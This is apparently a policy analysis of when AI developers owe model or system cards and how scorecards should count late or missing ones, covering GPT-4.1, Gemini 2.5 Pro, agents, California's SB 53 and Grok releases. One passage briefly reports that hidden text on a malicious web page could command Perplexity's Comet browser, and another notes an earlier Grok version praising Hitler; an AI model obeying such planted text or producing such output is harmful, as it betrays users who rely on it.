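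The narrowest rule covers only each company's flagship model, and some scorecards have in effect adopted it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the question about outside testing before deployment concerns one "specified model". OpenAI answered for o3 and listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. Missing cards for other models, such as GPT-4.1, could not affect that answer or OpenAI's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also assessed o3.

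The score for OpenAI's two launches that week depends on what a rater counts. A rater who checked only flagship models would find a card for o3 and record no lapse. One who counted launches would find a card for one of the two. One who counted individual models would find cards for two of five, because GPT-4.1 came in three sizes. Counting launches is fairer, since companies have good reason to describe closely related models in one document.

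The table summarises when each rule would require a card.

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | New agent on an existing model | Small update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every public release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an addendum is enough |
| Above the company's previous best | Depends on the test | Only if the rater assesses the whole system | Rarely |
| Raises a tracked risk | Probably not | If the agent can do substantially more than earlier systems | Only after an unexpected jump in ability |
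| Flagship only | No | No, unless the rater selects the agent | No |

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. Many agents run on a model that already has a card, so a developer might think the agent doesn't need its own. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of their case studies lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but their main findings list all four.) They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

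Leon Staufer, the lead author, argues that a card for the underlying model is not enough. He says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviours "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". Perplexity's web browser, Comet, for example, works through a task with little opportunity for the user to intervene, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to it. In 2025, security researchers discovered that text hidden in a malicious web page could give Comet commands. A model card from another company could hardly have warned users about this, because that company did not design the browser.

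Staufer and colleagues recorded whether they could find a card for each agent, not whether anyone had promised one, so the 26 agents without cards shouldn't be read as 26 omissions. All four cards they found came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had signed the White House commitments, while many of the other developers had not. Thirteen of the 30 agents are business platforms, and on many of these the customer configures the agent, so the platform's owner can't foresee every use. A rater who wants to penalise these companies should first say that the standard is the rater's own. The duty to publish a card should fall on the company that offers the agent to the public, and that company could refer to the model's card for anything the agent doesn't change.

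The rules differ widely in how they treat agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT Agent as a system in the same family as o3 that combines a research tool, a remote browser, a terminal and connections to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. A rater who compared only the underlying models might see no advance and ask for no card, although these tools let the system do things that a chatbot can't. OpenAI's framework handles this better because it covers any agent that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". Expecting a card for every public release is simpler, because the rater doesn't have to measure the increase.

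### Updates and addenda

Updates are the hardest case for a broad rule, because companies make so many of them. For some updates, OpenAI has added a short document to an existing card. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

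The addendum is about three pages long, but it includes results that a launch announcement would probably have left out. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the new version's accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and its rate of false answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. These changes are small and may be noise. Neither a flagship-only rule nor a previous-best rule would have required OpenAI to disclose them.

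OpenAI used the same approach for a larger release, GPT-5.2, in December 2025. The company's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for safeguards that had largely stayed the same. This is reasonable as long as the earlier cards accurately describe the new model's safeguards. A rater should check that the addendum names the new model, gives test results for that model and identifies what carries over.

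Allowing addenda largely answers the objection that a card for every release would be too much work. OpenAI could have covered GPT-4.1 in a few pages added to the GPT-4o card, giving the results of its usual tests and its reasons for expecting no new severe risk. The most workable rule is therefore to expect some safety document for every public release, including agents and updates that noticeably change a model's behaviour, and to require a full card only for a new flagship or a release that raises a tracked risk. Under this rule, OpenAI owed an addendum for GPT-4.1, and a rater could treat the missing addendum as a smaller lapse than a missing card for o3 would have been.

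### Can a page of test scores replace a card?

OpenAI eventually published some safety results for GPT-4.1 in its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). The hub reports four kinds of test: whether a model refuses to produce prohibited content, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it makes false statements, and whether it follows the right instructions when a developer's and a user's conflict. OpenAI includes the same tests in its system cards.

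According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of refusing prohibited requests and 0.86 on harder ones. It scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test that OpenAI scores on the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. GPT-4o mini and o3 both did better on StrongReject. When system-level instructions conflicted with a user's, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, which suggests that it followed the wrong instructions in more than a quarter of cases. Businesses building chatbots needed that last score in April, when SplxAI was trying to measure something similar, but OpenAI didn't launch the hub until 30 days after it released the model in the API.

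The hub leaves out much of what a card would contain. It has no results on biological, chemical or cyber risks, no account of training or safeguards, and no explanation of why OpenAI considered the model fit to release. It covers only text, although OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1's skill with images and video. The White House commitments list four things a report should include. The hub partly provides three of them (safety evaluations, performance limits and adversarial testing) and has nothing on the fourth, societal risks such as bias. OpenAI describes the hub as a "snapshot" and advises readers to consult its system cards for a more complete view, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

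A hub is also a poor historical record. OpenAI periodically updates its page and replaces tests that no longer distinguish between models. This helps people choosing a model today but makes it harder to establish what users could have known in May 2025, so a rater who relies on a hub should save a dated copy. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objects that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share. The same is true of much of a system card, but a card often includes findings from outside testers, and the hub does not.

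A scorecard with separate indicators for refusals, jailbreaks or false statements should give OpenAI credit for the hub on each of them. Even so, OpenAI did not publish a card or addendum for GPT-4.1.

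## When a card becomes late

OpenAI argued that it did not have to publish a card for GPT-4.1. Google agreed that it should publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but called the model "experimental" and said the card would come later. The card appeared on 16 April 2025, either three weeks late or two months early, depending on which event counts as the start. A rater therefore has to choose a start date and decide how many days to allow after it.

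### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), the announcement by Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, described it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the chatbot. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the announcement did not mention safety.

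Within days, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reports, saying on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". On 4 April it began charging developers for a "public preview" with higher usage limits, while keeping the free experimental version available, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The two versions seem to have been the same model. Both names end in "03-25" in Google's Gemini API changelog, and Google later used the experimental version's benchmark scores in the preview's card.

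Reporters were already asking for the card. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", but Nolan and Kahn found a week later that it had not appeared. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch. It was short and gave few safety test results. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and regular, separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". According to TIME, Google expanded the card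 to 17 pages on 28 April and added details of specific evaluations.

According to Google's log, the stable version came out on 17 June, 84 days after the launch. Google had released revised previews on 6 May and 5 June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the longer technical report to late June and describes this as months after the full release. By Google's dates, it was less than two weeks after the stable version, though about three months after the public first got the model.

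The dispute returned on 29 August, when 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by a group that campaigns for limits on AI development and addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, now lists 63 signatories. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. The letter is slightly unfair to Google on timing, since it has the card appearing "a month later". It asks Google to do three things:

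- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a specific timeline for safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the 25 March release. Google's reply, as TIME and Nolan reported it, included no timeline for future reports.

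### Three possible start dates

A rater could count a card's delay from first public access, the first day anyone who signs up can use the model, whether or not they pay. The rater could instead count from paid access, the day the company starts charging developers for the model, which is a sign that the company expects businesses to rely on it. A third option is general availability, the day the company declares a version stable and ready for production use.

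| Start date | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First card (16 April) | Expanded card (28 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public access | 25 March 2025 | 22 days after | 34 days after |
| Paid access through the API | 4 April 2025 | 12 days after | 24 days after |
| General availability | 17 June 2025 | 62 days before | 50 days before |

The date of paid access is hard to pin down, although using it looks like a sensible compromise. Google Cloud dates the preview on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers, to 9 April, which would make the card only seven days late. But Gemini Advanced was a paid subscription, so some people were in effect paying to use the model from the first day. The rule would also not cover any model that a company gives away, however many people use it.

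A worse problem with general availability is that some models never reach it. Google offered Gemini 2.0 Pro to developers from 5 February 2025 and did not schedule its shutdown until that December. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, has no entry for the model, only a footnote saying that Google released it as experimental. If the deadline is counted from general availability, the card for Gemini 2.0 Pro never became due.

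Major models can also remain in preview for months or never reach a stable release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down in March 2026, and its API log records no stable version in between. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview in early September 2026, more than six months after release, although the Future of Life Institute had by then graded Google on it as the company's flagship. Google published cards for both models, but a rule based on general availability would not have required either. Under such a rule, a company could avoid publishing a card by keeping the word "preview" in the model's name.

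First public access is the best of the three options. Launch posts and API logs make the date easy to establish, and the company can't change it by relabeling the release. It also matches the White House text, which provides for reports on "public releases" without limiting them to finished products.

### Google's case for the experimental label

Doshi told TechCrunch that an experimental release is meant to be limited. Google releases the model, collects feedback and improves it before the production launch, and then publishes a card describing the tests it has already run. This approach has some merit. Users find faults that a developer's own tests miss, and a card written in March would have described a version that Google revised twice before the stable release. If every trial required a full card, companies might run fewer trials and go straight to a full launch with less feedback. Google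 published the card two months before the production launch, earlier than Doshi's explanation suggested, but *Fortune* had by then been asking about it for two weeks.

The word "limited" is the weak point, because Google had opened this model to all its free users rather than to a few hundred invited testers. By mid-April, Kahn and Nolan report, it was also making the model widely available to US college students. The parliamentarians wrote that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

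Croft's comparison is a little harsh, because Google said it had tested the model before release. But if the tests were done, Google could have published the results on 25 March under the heading "experimental" and revised the card when it revised the model. In those three weeks, people needed to know how the version they had behaved, and a later, better version didn't help them learn that.

So a rater should ask who could get access and ignore the label. Lateness should be counted from the day anyone can sign up, so invitation-only trials and products that require individual approval don't count. Google Cloud's catalogue *Google models* lists a current example, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a version for defensive security work that Google offers only to customers on an approved list. This rule leaves out restricted models, which can be more dangerous than public ones. But developers' promises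 about cards concern public releases, and an outside rater would struggle to find out when a private trial began.

### Can a card be late if nobody promised a date?

The commitments set no deadline for a model's card, so Google can fairly say that a 22-day delay did not breach their wording. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, by publishing its first safety report almost a month after release with no mention of outside testing. The explicit violation PauseAI alleges is that Google would not say whether governments had taken part in the tests, even when reporters asked.

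The better reply is that a late card defeats the purpose of the promise. Transformer argued at the time that when companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way for outsiders to enforce good practice. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was by many accounts better than theirs. Google didn't publish specific results on dangerous capabilities until the end of April, when the model had been in public use for more than a month. The results were reassuring. According to TIME, Google found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

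A promise with no time limit would be worth very little, because a company could keep it by publishing a card after withdrawing the model. Google presumably didn't mean that in 2023, but if it had meant "within two months of release", it could have written that. It seems fair for a rater to assume a reasonable deadline, provided that the rater describes a card that misses it as late rather than describing the commitment as broken.

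A delay may also be a sign that safety testing was unfinished at release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested on X, in remarks quoted by Kahn and Nolan, that this might be true of Google. He also allowed for a more innocent explanation, a new policy of withholding results until all Google users had the model. Google's card partly supports the second explanation, since it describes evaluations and adversarial testing "prior to release". But the UK institute got the model only after launch, so at least some outside testing came late. The publication date alone can't settle which explanation is right, so a rater should penalise only the delay here and leave any suspicion of skipped tests to an indicator on testing.

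### How many days to allow

Two earlier delays at OpenAI help set a threshold. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and said the model did not score above "Medium" in any of the risk categories the company tracked. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, a critical post from that summer, reports that on 26 July OpenAI added a short section to its GPT-4o page giving an overall rating of medium risk, but no rating for each category and no account of its tests. The full system card came about 12 days later, in early August, and the critic who wrote the post was largely satisfied with it.

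In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out research tasks, without a card. The company says it had tested the tool rigorously, but by TIME's count it took 22 days to publish the card, as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Transformer had obtained some information about the tests by asking OpenAI directly. OpenAI deserves credit for answering, but the days should still count towards the delay, because other users couldn't read what it told one journalist.

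The table shows each delay, counted from first public access, and whether the card would be late under each of four possible thresholds. It includes xAI's Grok 4, whose card appeared after 42 days, and has a second row for Gemini 2.5 Pro's expanded card.

| Release | Public from | Delay | Same day | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | about 86 days | Late | Late | Late | In time |
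| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days | Late | Late | In time | In time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card (Google) | March 2025 | 22 days | Late | Late | In time | In time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expanded card (Google) | March 2025 | 34 days | Late | Late | Late | In time |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 42 days | Late | Late | Late | In time |

A 90-day threshold is useless for measuring lateness because it would count all four late cards here as on time, including GPT-4o's, which took nearly three months. But it might help raters decide when to record a card as omitted instead of late. All four cards appeared within 90 days, so a rater can reasonably make that change if a company has published nothing by then, as with GPT-4.1.

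A thirty-day limit is more defensible because writing a careful card takes time. If the card is due on release day, a company may rush its last tests or take safety staff off more useful work to write them up. A month would relieve much of that pressure, but it would also excuse both 22-day delays, including the one that provoked the lawmakers' letter. Google would be eight days inside the limit if a rater judged its short card of 16 April good enough to count, but four days over if the rater waited for the expanded version.

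The pace of releases is a stronger objection to a 30-day grace period. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, at intervals of 23 and 20 days. Under that rule, it could have published each of the first two cards after releasing the next model, so developers choosing between versions could have had a card only for an older one.

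The natural standard is to require the card on the day the model is released. The company chooses that date, so it can hold the model back until the card is ready. It should also have most of the content ready by then. Tests that finish later can go into a revised version, as some of Google's did on 28 April. But a strict same-day rule would treat a card published the next morning the same as one published three weeks later, and a rater working from public pages often can't establish the order of events that happened within a day or two of each other.

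A seven-day grace period allows for those slips and barely reduces accuracy. No delay in the table falls between one day and 21 days, so any grace period in that range would flag the same releases. A shorter period is better because many people decide whether to adopt a model soon after it comes out. The most workable rule is that a card is due on the day of first public access and counts as late after seven days. A company with a good reason to need longer could announce a date in advance, and the rater could mention this beside the score. Google's statement that its card was "forthcoming" would not have qualified, since it came eight days after the launch and named no date.

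Raters also need to consider the scorecard's evidence cutoff when they set the grace period. If a model has no card at the cutoff but its grace period hasn't ended, the rater can't tell whether the card will be late and should leave the release for the next edition. A one-week grace period affects only releases from the final week before the cutoff, while a 90-day period could affect a whole quarter's releases.

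### How promptly Google publishes cards now

Google has published model cards much more promptly in 2026. Its API log lists seven new general-purpose Gemini models between February and early September: 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's index of cards gives the date of each card's latest update, and for all seven models this is the day of release, so Google must have published each card by then and has not revised it since.

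Two of the seven, 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite, were previews when their cards came out. The Flash-Lite card appeared 65 days before the model became generally available. Google had also published the Gemini 3 Pro card while that model was in preview, in November 2025. In practice, Google has dropped the policy that Doshi described, which makes it harder to argue that the development process requires that policy. The parliamentarians asked for a timeline, and Google's practice now largely amounts to one, although Google could abandon it more easily than a published promise.

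The record is less clear for more specialised models. Google released Veo 3.1 Lite, a video generator, through its API on 31 March 2026, and the index dates its card to 8 April. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for controlling robots, came out on 14 April, and its card is dated 20 April. The cards may have been eight and six days late, or Google may have published them on time and revised them afterwards.

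The same ambiguity could mislead a rater about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index now dates that card to 27 June 2025, 94 days after first public access. A rater who took this as the publication date would calculate a delay more than four times the true one and find Google in breach of even a 90-day limit. To avoid such mistakes, raters should save a copy of each card when it first appears, or look for an archived one.

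Google's latest generation is harder to assess. The index dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety. The much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), from the same month, has sections on independent outside testing, which the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card lacked.

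Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and released it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The grace period for its card should start on 10 November, because an announcement alone doesn't give the public access to the model. On 23 November, 13 days after the release, Google DeepMind's index still had no separate entry for Carbon. Google may have published the card elsewhere or covered the model in another document, so a rater would need to check before deducting points. If Google had done neither, the card was already late under a one-week grace period, but would not have been late until 10 December under a 30-day one.

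## Deadlines and penalties set by law

The voluntary commitments contain no deadline, so Google could fairly say that its 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro broke none. California has since set a deadline by law for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice report to a regulator.

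### California's deadline

*SB 53* (2025), in the text held by AGORA, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website no later than when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer can also comply by including the required information in a system card or model card.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

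Outsiders will often struggle to apply this definition, because a company can release a model without saying how much computing power it used. A small, cheap model may also fall below the threshold however many people use it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

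The deadline depends on the word "deploy", which covers giving any outside party a model to use, copy, alter or build into other software. A company that sells a model only to approved customers has deployed it, so the legal deadline can fall before first public access, when most raters would start counting.

The Act exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim this exemption for an "experimental" release like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said it had put out partly to collect feedback. The claim looks weak for a model that anyone can use in a free chatbot, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

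SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to require a new report, so each company in effect sets its own criteria. The law therefore doesn't give raters a common rule for treating updates consistently across companies.

### What the report has to contain

Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight,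 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 leaves out much of what the White House commitments asked for in 2023. A company could comply without reporting anything about bias or how often its model makes false statements. The Act also sets no standard for the risk summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

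An earlier draft of the Act, described in the committee's July 2025 analysis, would have required developers to publish the results of outside risk assessments and say how much access the assessors had before deployment. The final Act requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The earlier wording was closer to what UK parliamentarians asked of Google in August 2025.

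Developers may also redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

### Enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic facts, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

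The Act sets no daily penalty rate for lateness. A court could treat a two-month delay as more severe than a two-day one, but the Act doesn't specify how much more severe, so a rater can't take a scale of deductions from it.

No one routinely checks whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public enforcement action under the Act, although the Attorney General could be investigating privately.

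Officials are still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover, as choices California has yet to make. The state passed further AI laws in 2026, but the ones that WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identifies as most discussed, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern independent auditing, not the deadline for transparency reports.

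### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish transparency reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed SB 315 in summer 2026, modelling it largely on the other two laws. The required contents closely follow California's, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that a system card or model card can satisfy them. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that, under the bill as legislators passed it, only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

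Most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to have a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The transparency report seems to be required from January 2027, but companies may have less to summarise in it until the framework duty begins.

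Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models in all three states. For 2026 releases, though, a rater can apply only California's deadline.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

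Companies that sign this chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and the company's reasons for releasing the model. A company can take up to 15 more business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report. This extension is about three weeks, almost the same time Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

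But this deadline applies to the regulator's copy. The public gets at most a summary, with high-level descriptions of the risk results and safeguards, and companies must publish one only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no date for publishing the summary, so a company could meet its European deadline on release day and publish its card weeks later, or never.

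### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply a legal deadline. xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, launched the model on 8 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) announced same-day access through the company's API, its coding tool Grok Build and every plan of the coding app Cursor, but didn't mention a model or system card. The legal site Lawfare had earlier named xAI among the labs that had not followed the best safety practices and that SB 53 would compel to be more open.

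Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the company released the model without a card or safety benchmarks. The article is not a strong source because it dates the public launch a day late, but the launch post supports its main point.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and was online by 17 July. The date on the title page doesn't prove when the card went online, so the delay was between six and nine days. A rater who allows seven days should count the card as on time only if it went online by 15 July.

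The table compares the card with California's list. The first seven items apply to all frontier developers and the last four only to large ones.

| California's requirement | Grok 4.5 card |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Given, through links |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Not given |
| Model's release date | Not given; the card has only its own date |
| Supported languages | No list, though xAI names six languages used in its refusal tests |
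| Types of output | Partly; xAI describes the model as primarily text-based |
| Intended uses | Given |
| Restrictions on use | Given, by reference to xAI's policies and terms |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Partly; covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, with little on loss of control |
| Results of those assessments | Test scores, but not the thresholds xAI applied |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Nothing on outside safety testing; outside groups ran some capability benchmarks |
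| Other steps taken under the framework | Describes safeguards without tying them to the framework |

The gaps don't prove that xAI broke the law, and no authority or court appears to have found that it did. SB 53 requires developers to publish the information on their websites, but not necessarily in a card, so xAI could have published some of it elsewhere. For example, the launch post gives the release date.

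The Act probably covers Grok 4.5, but this is also uncertain. xAI (2025) stated that its safety framework of December 2025 complied with SB 53, which suggests that the company considered itself covered. For Grok 4.5, it disclosed only that it had trained on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GB300 chips. If 20,000 chips each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A training run of that size could easily pass the threshold, but xAI has not given the figures needed to confirm that this one did.

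xAI should have had most of the safety results by launch day. xAI (2026), in the framework then in force, makes risk evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". If the company followed this policy, it could have published at least a summary on 8 July.

xAI says the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities, including its limitations, so that readers know where it is most useful. That is a legitimate aim, close to one that Mitchell and colleagues had for model cards in 2018. It also explains why the card opens with ten pages on coding, office work, research and search before it reaches cybersecurity on page 14. SB 53 has no requirement about a card's main purpose, so a rater shouldn't deduct points for this statement. The missing details about outside testing and risk thresholds are better grounds for a deduction.

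xAI revised the card on 20 July, and two of the changes affect how readers should judge the model's risks. The first version said that xAI had scored a test of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with safeguards on. The revised card gives the same scores, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry, but says that the tests in that section ran without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The scores therefore show what the underlying model knows and not what ordinary users can get from it.

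The other change concerns CyberGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. The first version compared Grok 4.5's 80.4% with 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused the tasks. The revision gives Opus 78.1%, using results from Anthropic's card, and adds two models that beat Grok. The first version therefore made Grok's hacking ability look far more unusual than it was.

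### Should raters adopt the legal deadline?

California's deadline is attractive to raters because a legislature set it, it is the same for every covered company, and it applies even if a company never promised a date. It also supports treating a card as due on the day of release, since companies must have their risk summaries ready by then.

The law's scope is much less useful than its deadline. A rater who penalised lateness only for models above 10^26 operations would have to guess which models those were, and would ignore a widely used model just below that threshold. Companies would also have a reason to keep their training figures secret. It makes more sense to apply the law's deadline to every public release the scorecard covers, and to state that this is the rater's own standard.

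A company can publish a card within the rater's seven-day grace period and still miss California's deadline. The rater should therefore print the number of days the card was delayed beside the score, and should not describe a card published within the grace period as legally on time. A late mark also does not mean that the company broke the law. If the Attorney General won a case over a missing report, the rater could record the ruling separately, since the court would have examined evidence that raters cannot obtain.

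### Do confidential reports earn credit?

Companies now send some of what they write about risk only to governments, including the EU's Model Reports. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The July 2025 draft would have made the assessments public, but legislators changed this before the bill passed.

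A company could argue that it deserves credit for these reports. Regulators can see details that would be dangerous to publish, and the Seoul commitments expressly allow companies to share such details with governments instead of the public. Giving no credit might also push companies to disclose information that would help attackers.

These are good reasons to value the reports, but not to count them as cards. Neither a business choosing a model nor the rater can read a confidential report, so the rater can't tell a thorough one from a few vague paragraphs. Where the law requires every large developer to file, filing is little evidence that a company is more open than the others. A confidential report should therefore get no credit on an indicator for publication, but it could get some on an indicator for government oversight if the regulator confirms receiving it. A company's own statement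 that it filed is weaker evidence, although SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false claims about complying with their frameworks.

Redactions deserve more generous treatment. If a company publishes a card on time, marks what it has removed and gives a specific reason, the rater can at least see the gap and judge whether the reason is plausible. The rater shouldn't deduct points for lateness or omission over a narrow redaction, such as one about a biological weapons test.

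## Whether publishing a card later repairs the lapse

When a company publishes a card after the deadline, the rater has to decide whether to remove all, part or none of the penalty. The clearest test case is xAI, which launched Grok 4 without a card and published one six weeks later. By the end of the year, the company's grade for risk assessment was better than before the launch.

### The release of Grok 4

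xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025. Developers could use the model through the company's API, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and xAI offered a $300-a-month subscription to Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several AI agents answer the same question and compare results. Public and paid access began together, so the start date is not in dispute as it was with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Musk's team claimed that Grok 4 beat every competitor on a range of tests. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI had published neither a model card nor official release notes, which made independent checks difficult. Shortly before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to apologise. Willison (2025) wrote that the company would need to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and added that Grok 4 did not even have a model card.

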